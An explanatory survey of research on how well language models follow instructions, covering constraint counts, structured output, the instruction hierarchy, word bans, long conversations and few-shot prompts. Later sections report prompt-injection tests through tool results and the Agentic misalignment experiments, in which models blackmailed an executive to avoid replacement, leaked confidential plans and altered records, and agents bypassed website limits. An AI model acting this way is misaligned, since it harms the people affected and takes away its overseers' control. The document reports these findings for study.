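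Other tests vary the structure of the constraints. *LIFT* (2026) includes rules that apply to only part of an answer, and *IFHierBench* (2026) places constraints inside other constraints. In *IFHierBench*, models handled flat lists of constraints well, but accuracy dropped sharply as nesting deepened. The best of the seven models scored barely above 50 percent.

Researchers use a language model to judge whether responses follow instructions that a program can't check, such as writing for children or keeping a friendly tone. *ComplexIF* has a separate set of these tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. This result calls for some caution because the same model wrote the tasks, decided which were solvable and served as one of the three judges. Changing the judge moved scores by 5 to 9 points but barely changed the ranking.

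A language model is a poor substitute for a program when judging whether answers follow rules that a program can check. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models ten such instructions at once. A program's checks showed that 21.3 percent of answers met all ten, but GPT-4o judged that 65.7 percent did. Neither method works for an instruction about how to do the task if following it leaves no trace in the answer. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually.

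### What happens as instructions accumulate?

Prompts for real software often contain far more than three constraints. The agent instructions collected in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing a list of required words, which grew from 10 words to 500. At 500, the best models included 68 percent of the words. Some reasoning models included almost every word until the list reached a certain length, then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

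Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI software, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models could include all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. With 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included 99 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. The models also failed in new ways. Claude refused some requests because words such as "anthrax" set off a safety filter, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical.

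These figures give the share of words included. The share of reports that include every word is much lower, since 99 percent of 5,000 still leaves about 50 words missing. If a model meets each instruction with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, it meets all n instructions with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.98,

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 and 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

A model that follows each instruction 98 percent of the time would follow all 20 instructions in a prompt about 67 percent of the time, and all 100 in a longer prompt only 13 percent of the time. To follow all 100 in 90 percent of answers, it would need to follow each one 99.9 percent of the time.

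Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how often models met every rule in a prompt. The models wrote a short essay under five rules about its form, such as an exact closing sentence, plus a growing list of words to include or avoid. The table shows Claude Sonnet 5's results. The third column gives the per-rule success rate that would produce each result if the rules were independent. The last column gives the results expected if the per-rule rate at 10 rules had held.

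| Rules | Essays meeting every rule | Implied rate per rule | Prediction from 10 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% | – |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | – | 60% |

Compliance fell much faster than multiplication predicts, even though the added rules were easier than the first five. This may be partly because it gets harder to write a sensible essay of limited length as the list of required words grows. The other four models also scored zero or almost zero at 80 rules, whether Eliav wrote the rules as a list, a table or prose.

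The type of rule matters as much as the number. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven constraints, fewer than half of its answers met them all. The same model included nearly all of 5,000 required words in Arize's test. A model has to include a required word only once, whereas a rule about the number of sentences applies until the answer ends. In Vasileva's test, the models always met an exact sentence count when it was the only constraint, but averaged over all numbers of constraints, they met it 54 percent of the time. For avoiding a particular word, the rate fell only from 98 to 90 percent.

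Kutomanov removed such differences by making all the rules alike. Each rule required GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly. Developers can use such a measure to compare models, but not to determine how many ordinary instructions a prompt can hold.

### Why independence is only an approximation

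The formula pⁿ assumes that p stays the same as instructions accumulate. In Vasileva's experiment it fell. With k constraints, the average rate for a single constraint was close to

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

which gives 41 percent at eight constraints.

The formula also assumes that a model that fails one instruction is no more likely to fail another. Vasileva measured this with the coefficient φ, which is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The average was only 0.067, but it was about 0.5 for some pairs of instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, if a prompt asks for six sentences whose first letters spell "kettle", an answer with five sentences breaks both rules. Shared failures make full compliance more likely than the formula predicts. If a model meets each of two rules 90 percent of the time and always fails them together, it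 meets both 90 percent of the time, while the formula gives 81 percent.

Applying the formula to an average over several models can underestimate full compliance, even when each model's failures are independent. At eight constraints, raising Vasileva's average rate of 41 percent to the eighth power predicts full compliance of less than 0.1 percent, but the observed rate was 5.7 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from mixing strong and weak models. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. Their average is 50 percent, which predicts full compliance of 0.4 percent (0.5⁸). But the stronger model meets all eight constraints 43 percent of the time, so the true average for the pair is about 22 percent. Developers should therefore apply the formula to one model and one kind of prompt at a time.

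Several failures can also share one cause. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva asked models to select items from pictures under several constraints, and φ was 0.89. A model that misread the picture tended to fail every constraint.

Repeated attempts at the same prompt aren't independent. Vasileva had three models try each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer met every constraint. The largest gains in success rate were 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected from independent attempts, and some prompts kept failing. Asking the models to plan before writing did not help consistently. Asking them to check and revise their answers helped one model substantially and two others little or not at all.

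### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Software that uses a model's answer often needs it in an exact format. A common one is JSON, which stores data as named fields with values. A complaints department might want

`{"urgency": "urgent"}`

with "routine" as the only other permitted value. A developer can ask for this in the prompt, but then compliance is a matter of probability. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that Llama 3.3 70B's compliance with a request for JSON fell by 50 points when the prompt also contained a maths problem, though the test had only six prompts of this kind. Even a compliance rate of 99 percent would give a company 100 unusable answers in every 10,000.

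Constrained decoding enforces the format instead. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields and values. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid document and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so softmax gives the invalid tokens zero probability and divides all the probability among the valid ones.

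At the first step of the example, the model may favour "Here", as in "Here is the JSON you asked for". The schema requires an opening brace, so the program blocks "Here" and every other token that doesn't begin with one. The field name and punctuation follow in the same way, since the schema leaves no choice about them. The model has a real choice only when it reaches the value. Suppose it would like to write "high", and that each possible value is a single token:

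| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| high | 0.70 | 0 |
| routine | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| urgent | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The program blocks "high" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.30. It then permits only the closing quotation mark and brace, which complete the document.

The result is valid JSON, but it is probably wrong. The model put most of its probability on "high", which means much the same as "urgent", but with "high" blocked, "routine" is now the more likely output. The program checks only whether a token fits the schema, not what it means. Enforcing a format works best when the developer also names the two permitted values in the prompt, which should move probability from "high" to "urgent" before the program blocks any tokens.

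Constrained decoding can make output follow a schema, but it can't make the content true. If the schema requires an order number and the customer gave none, the model has to make one up, unless the schema also permits an empty value. If it requires a text field named "summary", an insulting or false summary still satisfies it. The output can also break the format if it reaches its maximum length before the closing brace. Constrained decoding can replace instructions about fields, types and permitted values, but tone, relevance and accuracy still depend on the model and the prompt.

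### Why Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's instructions

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits a project's files and runs commands. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable drop in their results on its coding evaluations.

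One change concerned code comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers. The instruction in the old prompt was to "default to writing no comments" and to keep any comment to one short line. Anthropic had added this rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments. It accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, since some users want documentation and some complex code needs a long explanation. The instruction in the new prompt is to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

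The old rule set the same limit for every project, while the new one varies with the project. The new rule is also harder to test, because a program can easily find a comment longer than one line, but someone has to judge whether a comment suits the surrounding code.

Two members of the team, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, gave more detail in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview published by Willison (2026). Wu said that some instructions had been right in about 90 percent of cases but had applied in all of them. One required Claude to verify every change to a user interface, which wastes effort when the user only wants a word replaced. Other instructions could conflict with users' requests. The team kept the full prompt for older models, which are less able to handle such cases without instructions.

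OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. In its advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, the company reports that leaner system prompts raised scores in a sample of its coding tests by roughly 10 to 15 percent and reduced the number of tokens by 41 to 66 percent.

Arize concluded almost the opposite from its test, that prompts can now be extremely detailed. The two findings are compatible because Arize measured whether models can follow thousands of simple instructions, while Anthropic asked whether its own instructions were worth following. A rule that is right 90 percent of the time does more harm when a model follows it more reliably, because the model also applies it in the 10 percent of cases where it is wrong.

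Anthropic's result shows that a capable model can do without many detailed rules when its training or the surrounding files already lead to the right behaviour. Because Anthropic removed many rules at once, the result doesn't show which ones were useless. Some may have helped and others hurt, with little net effect on the score. The result also doesn't apply to facts that a model cannot guess, such as a company's refund policy. Anthropic still advises developers to write down the unexpected features of their projects.

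Coding evaluations typically run the finished program against a set of tests. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the score would be the same with the old comment rule, the new one or none. Such an evaluation could also miss a small drop in performance. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 80 percent, for example, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points. Anthropic's post gives neither scores nor the number of tasks.

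Rare accidents are even harder to detect. Anthropic originally wrote strong rules partly to stop Claude from deleting files. If a shorter prompt led to one wrongful deletion in 5,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions would most likely find none. Wu told Willison that the team is not completely confident in its changes to the prompt. The team is adding separate tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as Claude telling them to go to sleep or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue.

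## When do instructions fail to hold?

In most of the tests so far, the instructions were compatible with each other and appeared shortly before the answer. Real prompts are often less tidy. A user may ask for something the developer has ruled out, a rule may name something the model has to avoid, or a rule may come at the start of a conversation that has gone on for hours.

### Conflicting instructions

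If the complaints department's system prompt asks for fewer than five sentences and an employee types "Summarise this in at least ten sentences", no answer can satisfy both. Model developers resolve such conflicts with a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt outranks the user's message, which outranks text that arrives through tools, such as a web page or an email.

Models learn this ranking of instruction sources in post-training. Developers can give a model prompts in which two sources conflict and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked one, but nothing in the software guarantees that the model will follow that source later.

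In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well the ranking held in six models of the time. They took 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as writing in English or French, or writing at least 300 words or fewer than 50. They put one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped the two, which made 1,200 prompts. A program checked the answers. The swap matters because a model that ignored the ranking and always wrote in English would still obey the system prompt in half of the language conflicts.

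The table shows what percentage of answers to simply worded prompts met the system prompt's constraint. In the last column, the system prompt also told the model that it must always follow the constraint.

| Model | One constraint, no conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
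| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

Across all versions of the test, the models' average obedience rates ranged from 9.6 to 45.8 percent. A rate can be low partly because some answers meet neither constraint, such as an answer half in French and half in English. Geng and colleagues also calculate a ratio that leaves out such answers. If a model followed the system prompt in 40 answers, the user in 10 and neither in 50, its obedience rate would be 40 percent but its ratio would be 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.8.

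Two models did not reliably follow the system prompt even when they pointed out that it conflicted with the user's request. GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 12 percent of its answers. In those answers it almost never followed the user, but it met neither constraint about half the time. Llama 70B pointed out the conflict in 20 percent of its answers, and in those it followed the user slightly more often than the system prompt.

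Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, running each conflict five times. Some users ask directly for what the system prompt forbids, while others ask indirectly, for example by requesting "a couple of examples" when the word "example" is off limits. The average compliance rate was 84.6 percent, with 98.3 percent for GPT-5.4, 93.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4 percent for Qwen 3 235B. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the average was 96.6 percent. The two studies use different conflicts, and *IH-Benchmark* counts a refusal as a success when the system prompt forbids something, but the scoring alone is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4o's results and GPT-5.4's.

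Compliance varied widely by type of rule. Models kept to a list of permitted topics 97.1 percent of the time. When one tool was forbidden, they avoided it 89.5 percent of the time. When the system prompt banned all tool calls, they complied only 53.2 percent of the time.

McCauley and colleagues, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, also tested a common attack called prompt injection by hiding instructions in the content that tools returned, such as a product description. Average compliance with the hierarchy fell to 69.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4 percent of them. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 percent when the conflict came from the user but 61.2 percent when it came from a tool, so a developer can't infer a model's resistance to tool conflicts from its resistance to user conflicts, or the reverse.

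Some models don't apply the ranking at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some were unaffected by an instruction's position. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from its internal vectors which instruction it would follow, and they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent by shifting those vectors. They tested this on one model and four conflicts. A vector that predicts which instruction the model will follow doesn't necessarily represent which instruction has authority.

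In practice, many conflicts between instructions are accidental. When Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user's instructions and other instruction files conflicted. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason more. It is better to delete one of the instructions than to rely on the model to rank them.

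### Prohibited words and topics

A prohibition usually names what it forbids, which puts the forbidden word into the prompt. Attention to that word can raise its score, while "do not" lowers it. Suppose the mention adds 1 to the score. A prohibition that subtracts 3 then makes the word less likely, but one that subtracts only 0.5 leaves it more likely than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reported that mentioning a topic in the prompt made models of the time more likely to raise it, even when the prompt told them not to. In one of its examples, an assistant that answers questions about British universities has to avoid discussing American ones.

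Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a ban on a word fails in Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. Rana wrote 2,500 prompts with one obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded the probability P₀ that the model would give that answer. Rana then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The share of answers that broke the ban followed the curve

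share = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

This gives a failure rate of 5 percent for a word the model would almost never have written without the ban, 17 percent for one with a probability of 0.5, and 45 percent for one it was certain to write. P₀ is the training prior for that word, so bans fail more often when the prior is stronger. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely.

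Naming the word explains only a minority of the failures. The ban made the word more likely in 27 percent of failures, compared with 13 percent of successful bans. In most of the other failures, the ban had too little effect. Among words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when it succeeded and by 0.19 when it failed. Rana acknowledges that part of this difference follows from the definition of failure, because a word can remain the model's top choice only if its probability stays high.

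The test is also unusually hard because the model had to answer in exactly one word, and the ban removed the only good answer. A ban on "unfortunately" in a letter to a customer leaves many other ways to express the same thing.

Psychologists have found that trying not to think of a white bear brings it to mind more than usual. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) looked for a similar rebound in language models by measuring token probabilities, which don't show how often a forbidden word would appear in a complete answer. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined the models' internal vectors instead. A concept was easiest to recover from these vectors when the prompt simply mentioned it, harder when the prompt forbade it, and far harder when the prompt left it out. Forbidding a concept therefore made it more available than leaving it out, but not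 consistently more available than mentioning it.

Strong recent models rarely break a ban on a word. In Vasileva's test, models avoided a forbidden word at least 90 percent of the time, even alongside many other constraints. In *IH-Benchmark*, where users try to make models break their rules, GPT-5.4 followed the group of rules that includes word bans 97.9 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 91.7 percent of the time. These tests count violations and don't compare a ban with a prompt that never names the word, so they don't show whether naming a word still raises its score in these models.

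When a ban fails, it often helps to state what the model should write instead. "Refer to the customer as the complainant" gives the model an alternative without repeating the insult the developer wants to keep out. For words the model is strongly inclined to use, Rana suggests filtering the finished text. A program can search a summary for a banned word and request another version if it finds one.

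### Prohibited actions

Filtering works for text because a program can check the text before anyone sees it. But an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, may already have sent an email or deleted a file by the time someone reads the log.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes 2025 experiments in which models managed the email of a fictional company. The system prompt gave the model the primary goal of serving American interests. The model learned from the emails that the company was abandoning this goal, that an executive, Kyle, would replace it that afternoon with a model that shared the company's new priorities, and that Kyle was having an affair. In a second scenario, someone who claimed to work for a competitor asked the model for confidential defence blueprints. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 percent of runs of the first scenario and leaked the blueprints in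 96 percent of runs of the second.

Anthropic then added three rules to the system prompt, telling the model not to jeopardise human safety, use personal affairs as leverage, or disclose confidential information to outsiders. Blackmail and leaking both became less common, but the explicit bans still failed in 37 percent of the runs testing blackmail and 75 percent of those testing leaks. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so chance can't explain the decreases.

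The rules and the goal they competed with were both in the system prompt, so ranking system prompts above user messages could not determine which to follow. The researchers also wrote the scenarios so that the harmful act looked like the only way to achieve the goal. When they removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, none of the 16 models tested blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked a document, in one of 100 runs.

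The rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would do such things at work. Anthropic revised the scenarios repeatedly to draw out harmful behaviour, placed the important facts close together and left the model few options. Anthropic knew of no comparable case in real use. Comparing the rates with and without the rules is more informative, because nothing else changed. Artificial scenarios might also understate the problem. In a separate version, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

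*From 8B to Frontier*, a study published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, repeated the scenarios with 22 models and an instruction not to jeopardise human safety. The table shows how often some of the models used blackmail.

| Model | Without the safety instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
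| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

The same instruction stopped most of the blackmail in some models and made no difference in another. Its effect also varied by behavior. With the instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro still blackmailed in 64 percent of runs, but its rate of leaking documents fell from 54 to 12 percent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0 or 1 percent under every condition, including prompts that told them no human would review their actions. For Claude, the improvement came from training. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had reduced the rate of such behaviour to zero by training the model on a small set of conversations in which it advises a user about an ethical dilemma.

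A reader of the LessWrong study suspected that the newest models had recognised the scenario as a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. This is a serious objection to treating the zeros as proof of safety, given how differently Claude Opus 4 behaved when it believed it was in a test. Other scenarios still produce failures. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic described further simulated cases in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program.

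Claude has also bypassed restrictions outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier. Some of the restrictions were technical barriers rather than prompt instructions, so the cases don't show how often written bans fail. They do suggest that an agent may work around a limit to finish its task.

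### Long conversations

People often give a model its instructions bit by bit. A user might ask for a summary of a complaint, then mention that it is for a manager, then ask for two sentences, and finally add that it must not include the customer's name. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. The models performed 39 percent worse on average than when they received the full instructions in one message. Their ability declined somewhat, but most of the loss came from less reliable results. Once a model had gone wrong, it generally didn't recover.

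One reason an instruction can weaken over a conversation is that the model's attention is spread over more and more text. The weights in each attention step add up to 1, so a longer sequence leaves less weight for each token unless the model scores some tokens higher than others. If every token received the same attention score, a 500-token system prompt would get half of the weight in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1 percent in one of 50,000.

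A model can counteract this by giving important tokens higher scores. Attention weights come from the same softmax formula as token probabilities, so to keep half of the weight at 50,000 tokens, the system prompt's tokens would need scores higher than the rest by

ln(49,500 / 500) ≈ 4.6

At a million tokens, the required advantage would be about 7.6. It grows slowly, so dilution doesn't make forgetting inevitable, but the model must learn to maintain the advantage over long distances. Anthropic notes that models get less practice at this because training data usually contains more short sequences than long ones. It calls the gradual loss of recall accuracy as the sequence grows "context rot", and has observed it in all models, though to different degrees.

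Instructions can also fail because the model relies on its own earlier text. If the model writes a four-sentence summary before the user asks for two sentences, that summary stays in the sequence and influences the next attempt. A wrong guess about the summary's purpose stays there too. This can happen within a few hundred tokens, long before dilution matters.

An experiment could separate the two by changing one at a time. Adding irrelevant text to a conversation would test dilution, while replacing the model's early mistakes with correct replies of the same length would test reliance on its own text. Two existing results point towards the model's reliance on its own text. Models in Laban and Hayashi's simulations failed to recover from wrong turns, and *ComplexIF* found that conversations of ten user messages were no harder than conversations of four.

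In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that models keep their abilities in these conversations but misread what the user wants. They report that a method built on this idea greatly reduces the loss. Their explanation fits reasonably well with models' reliance on earlier text, since a misreading does more damage when the model keeps building on it.

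Training can remove much of the performance loss that occurs when a model receives a task in pieces over a conversation, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used two copies of the same model. One copy received the full task in a single message, the other received it in pieces, and training pushed the second copy's answers towards those of the first. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. This suggests that the models could already do the tasks but had not learned to do them when the tasks arrived in pieces.

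Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that even frontier models still performed worse when instructions arrived in pieces. There are signs of progress on fading instructions. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models sometimes needed an instruction repeated, or gave more weight to instructions at the end than at the start. With its newest models, the company found that it could remove the repeated instructions from Claude Code. This evidence comes from one company's experience with one product, and it concerns the position of instructions, not whether models recover from a mistake.

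### Restating, shortening and enforcing

The easiest remedy is to restate the instruction more firmly or closer to the point where it applies. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley and colleagues added clauses, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, to 99 system prompts that each stated a rule plainly. Average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent, and Qwen 3 235B's rose from 33.1 to 70.6 percent. When they also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, the average fell to 85.0 percent, but an answer then had to both obey the rule and contain the refusal to count as a success. Emphasis helped less with the older models that Geng and colleagues tested. Restating a rule can counter dilution, but it does not remove a wrong early answer from the conversation.

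Shortening the sequence can remove both the excess text and the mistakes. A user can do this by opening a new conversation and putting everything learned so far into one message, which turns the harder of Laban and Hayashi's two conditions into the easier one. Agents need an automatic version, which Anthropic calls compaction. When a conversation approaches the maximum length, Claude Code has the model summarise it, then starts a new sequence with the summary and the five most recently used files. An agent can also keep notes in a file to read later, or hand parts of the work to other agents, each of which may read tens of thousands of tokens but returns a summary of one or two thousand.

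A summary can also omit instructions. If a user says in the third message that a folder must stay untouched and the summary leaves this out, the rule is no longer in the model's context. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. Developers can reduce this risk by copying standing rules word for word into each new sequence instead of having the model summarise them.

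For actions that must never happen, a limit outside the model is more dependable. An agent acts by writing a request, such as "refund £400 to this customer", which a separate program carries out. That program can reject any refund above £50, regardless of the prompt or how the model interprets it. Models obeyed the blanket ban on tools only 53.2 percent of the time, but a developer can easily enforce it by disconnecting the tools. In *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic recommends requiring human approval for actions with irreversible consequences and carefully considering which information an agent needs. After the incidents on real websites, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

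A permission enforces only the limits written into it. The refund program would still allow eight refunds of £50 to the same customer unless it also checked the total. A permission also can't restrict the purpose of an action, so an agent allowed to email customers could send one of them another customer's address. Some of Claude's workarounds in October got past limits in its own web-fetching tool because another permitted route led to the same result.

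## What do examples in the prompt change?

A few-shot prompt for sorting complaints might label "The kettle sparks when I plug it in" as "urgent" and "The lid is a slightly different blue from the photo" as "routine", then give the model the next complaint.

### Four kinds of information

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) distinguish four things that examples convey. In the complaints prompt, these are the format (a complaint, then one word), the allowed answers ("urgent" and "routine"), the kind of input (short messages from customers), and the rule that links a complaint to its label. People usually write examples to convey the rule.

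Min and colleagues tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. They then corrupted one kind of information in the examples at a time.

| Information | How they spoiled it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Labels drawn at random from the allowed answers | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Kind of input | Sentences from an unrelated collection | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
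| Allowed answers | Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower |
| Format | Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | No better than having no examples |

The loss from random English words almost disappeared when the models scored how likely the input was given each label, rather than how likely each label was given the input.

Losing the rule reduced performance the least, which Min and colleagues explain by what the models already knew. A model learns from ordinary text that "a charming film" goes with the word "positive". It needs examples mainly to see that the task is to judge sentiment and that the answer is one of two words. However, their result is an average, and in the most extreme case random labels reduced performance by nearly 14 points. They also tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as writing summaries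 or letters.

### Do models learn the rule?

Later work showed that correct labels matter more in some conditions than earlier results suggested. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that their effect varied with the set-up, including the wording of the template and the size of the model. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all datasets when the researchers chose examples similar to the input. A model presumably relies more on an example's label when the example closely resembles the input.

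In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the examples, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". Unlike random labels, flipped labels follow a rule that a model can learn. The researchers still marked answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its accuracy, while one that followed them would fall below 50 percent. The strongest InstructGPT model they tested fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, not far from the 9.7 percent that perfect reversal would have given. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

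In another test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so models could work out what the labels meant only from the examples. Large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. Large models could therefore already learn a rule from examples in 2023.

Post-training had a mixed effect on this ability. With all labels flipped, PaLM, a Google model, followed them often enough that its accuracy fell as low as 31 percent, but the accuracy of its instruction-trained version never fell below the level of guessing. The instruction-trained version was better at learning new labels such as "foo" and "bar", but it relied more on the ordinary meaning of familiar ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though that training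 included none.

These results suggest that if a company uses "urgent" in an unusual sense, renaming the label to something like "queue A" would help the model learn the company's rule, because the usual meaning of "urgent" would no longer interfere.

Small models still struggle with flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched the flipped label 51.6 percent of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6 percent on another. The study also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero as evidence that the models never learned the new rule. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, so it is always zero when there are only two labels. The match rates near 50 percent are better evidence that the models didn't learn the rule, since guessing would produce similar rates.

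Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) take a position between the two sides in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They found that a model's predictions almost always depend on the labels in the examples and that models can learn new tasks from the examples, but that preferences from training are hard to overcome completely this way.

### Order and balance

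Examples also influence a model in ways the user doesn't intend. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and tried them in every order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3 percent, barely better than guessing, to 93.4 percent, depending on the order. In a prompt with only two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5 to 51.3 percent.

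They traced much of this to two tendencies. Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that appears most often in the examples. When the prompt has only one example, the model often repeats its label. On a test with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0 percent without examples to 25.9 percent with one. Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. In one prompt, the first three examples were positive and the last was negative, and the model labeled nearly 90 percent of the reviews negative.

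GPT-3 also tends to favour labels that are common words, a bias that comes from training rather than from the examples. With no examples in the prompt, it chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test contained equal numbers of both.

Small models from 2024 and 2025 still show such effects. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) asked five of these models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared the mix of answers with the true mix using the total variation distance, which adds up the excess shares of the categories a model chose too often. For Llama 3.2 3B, the distance was 0.26 without examples and 0.607 with a single example labelled "neutral". Each category made up a third of the test, so a distance of 0.607 means the model put about 94 percent of its answers (0.333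 + 0.607) in one category. The example's label had no significant effect on Mistral 7B.

### Correcting the bias with an empty input

If a prompt favours one label regardless of the input, a user can measure that preference and remove it. Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration. They replace the input with something that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and record the probability of each label. Without bias, two labels would get 0.5 each. They then divide the probabilities for every real input by those for the empty one. To turn the results back into probabilities, one can divide them by their sum:

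qᵢ = (pᵢ / eᵢ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ / eⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of label i for the real input, eᵢ is its probability for the empty input, and qᵢ is the corrected probability. Suppose a prompt for judging reviews leans towards "positive":

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real review divided by empty input | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| After correction | 0.39 | 0.61 |

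The two quotients add up to 2.190, so the corrected probability of "positive" is 0.857 / 2.190, or about 0.39, and the answer changes to "negative". The model gave "positive" a lower probability with the review than without it, so the review was evidence for "negative". With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

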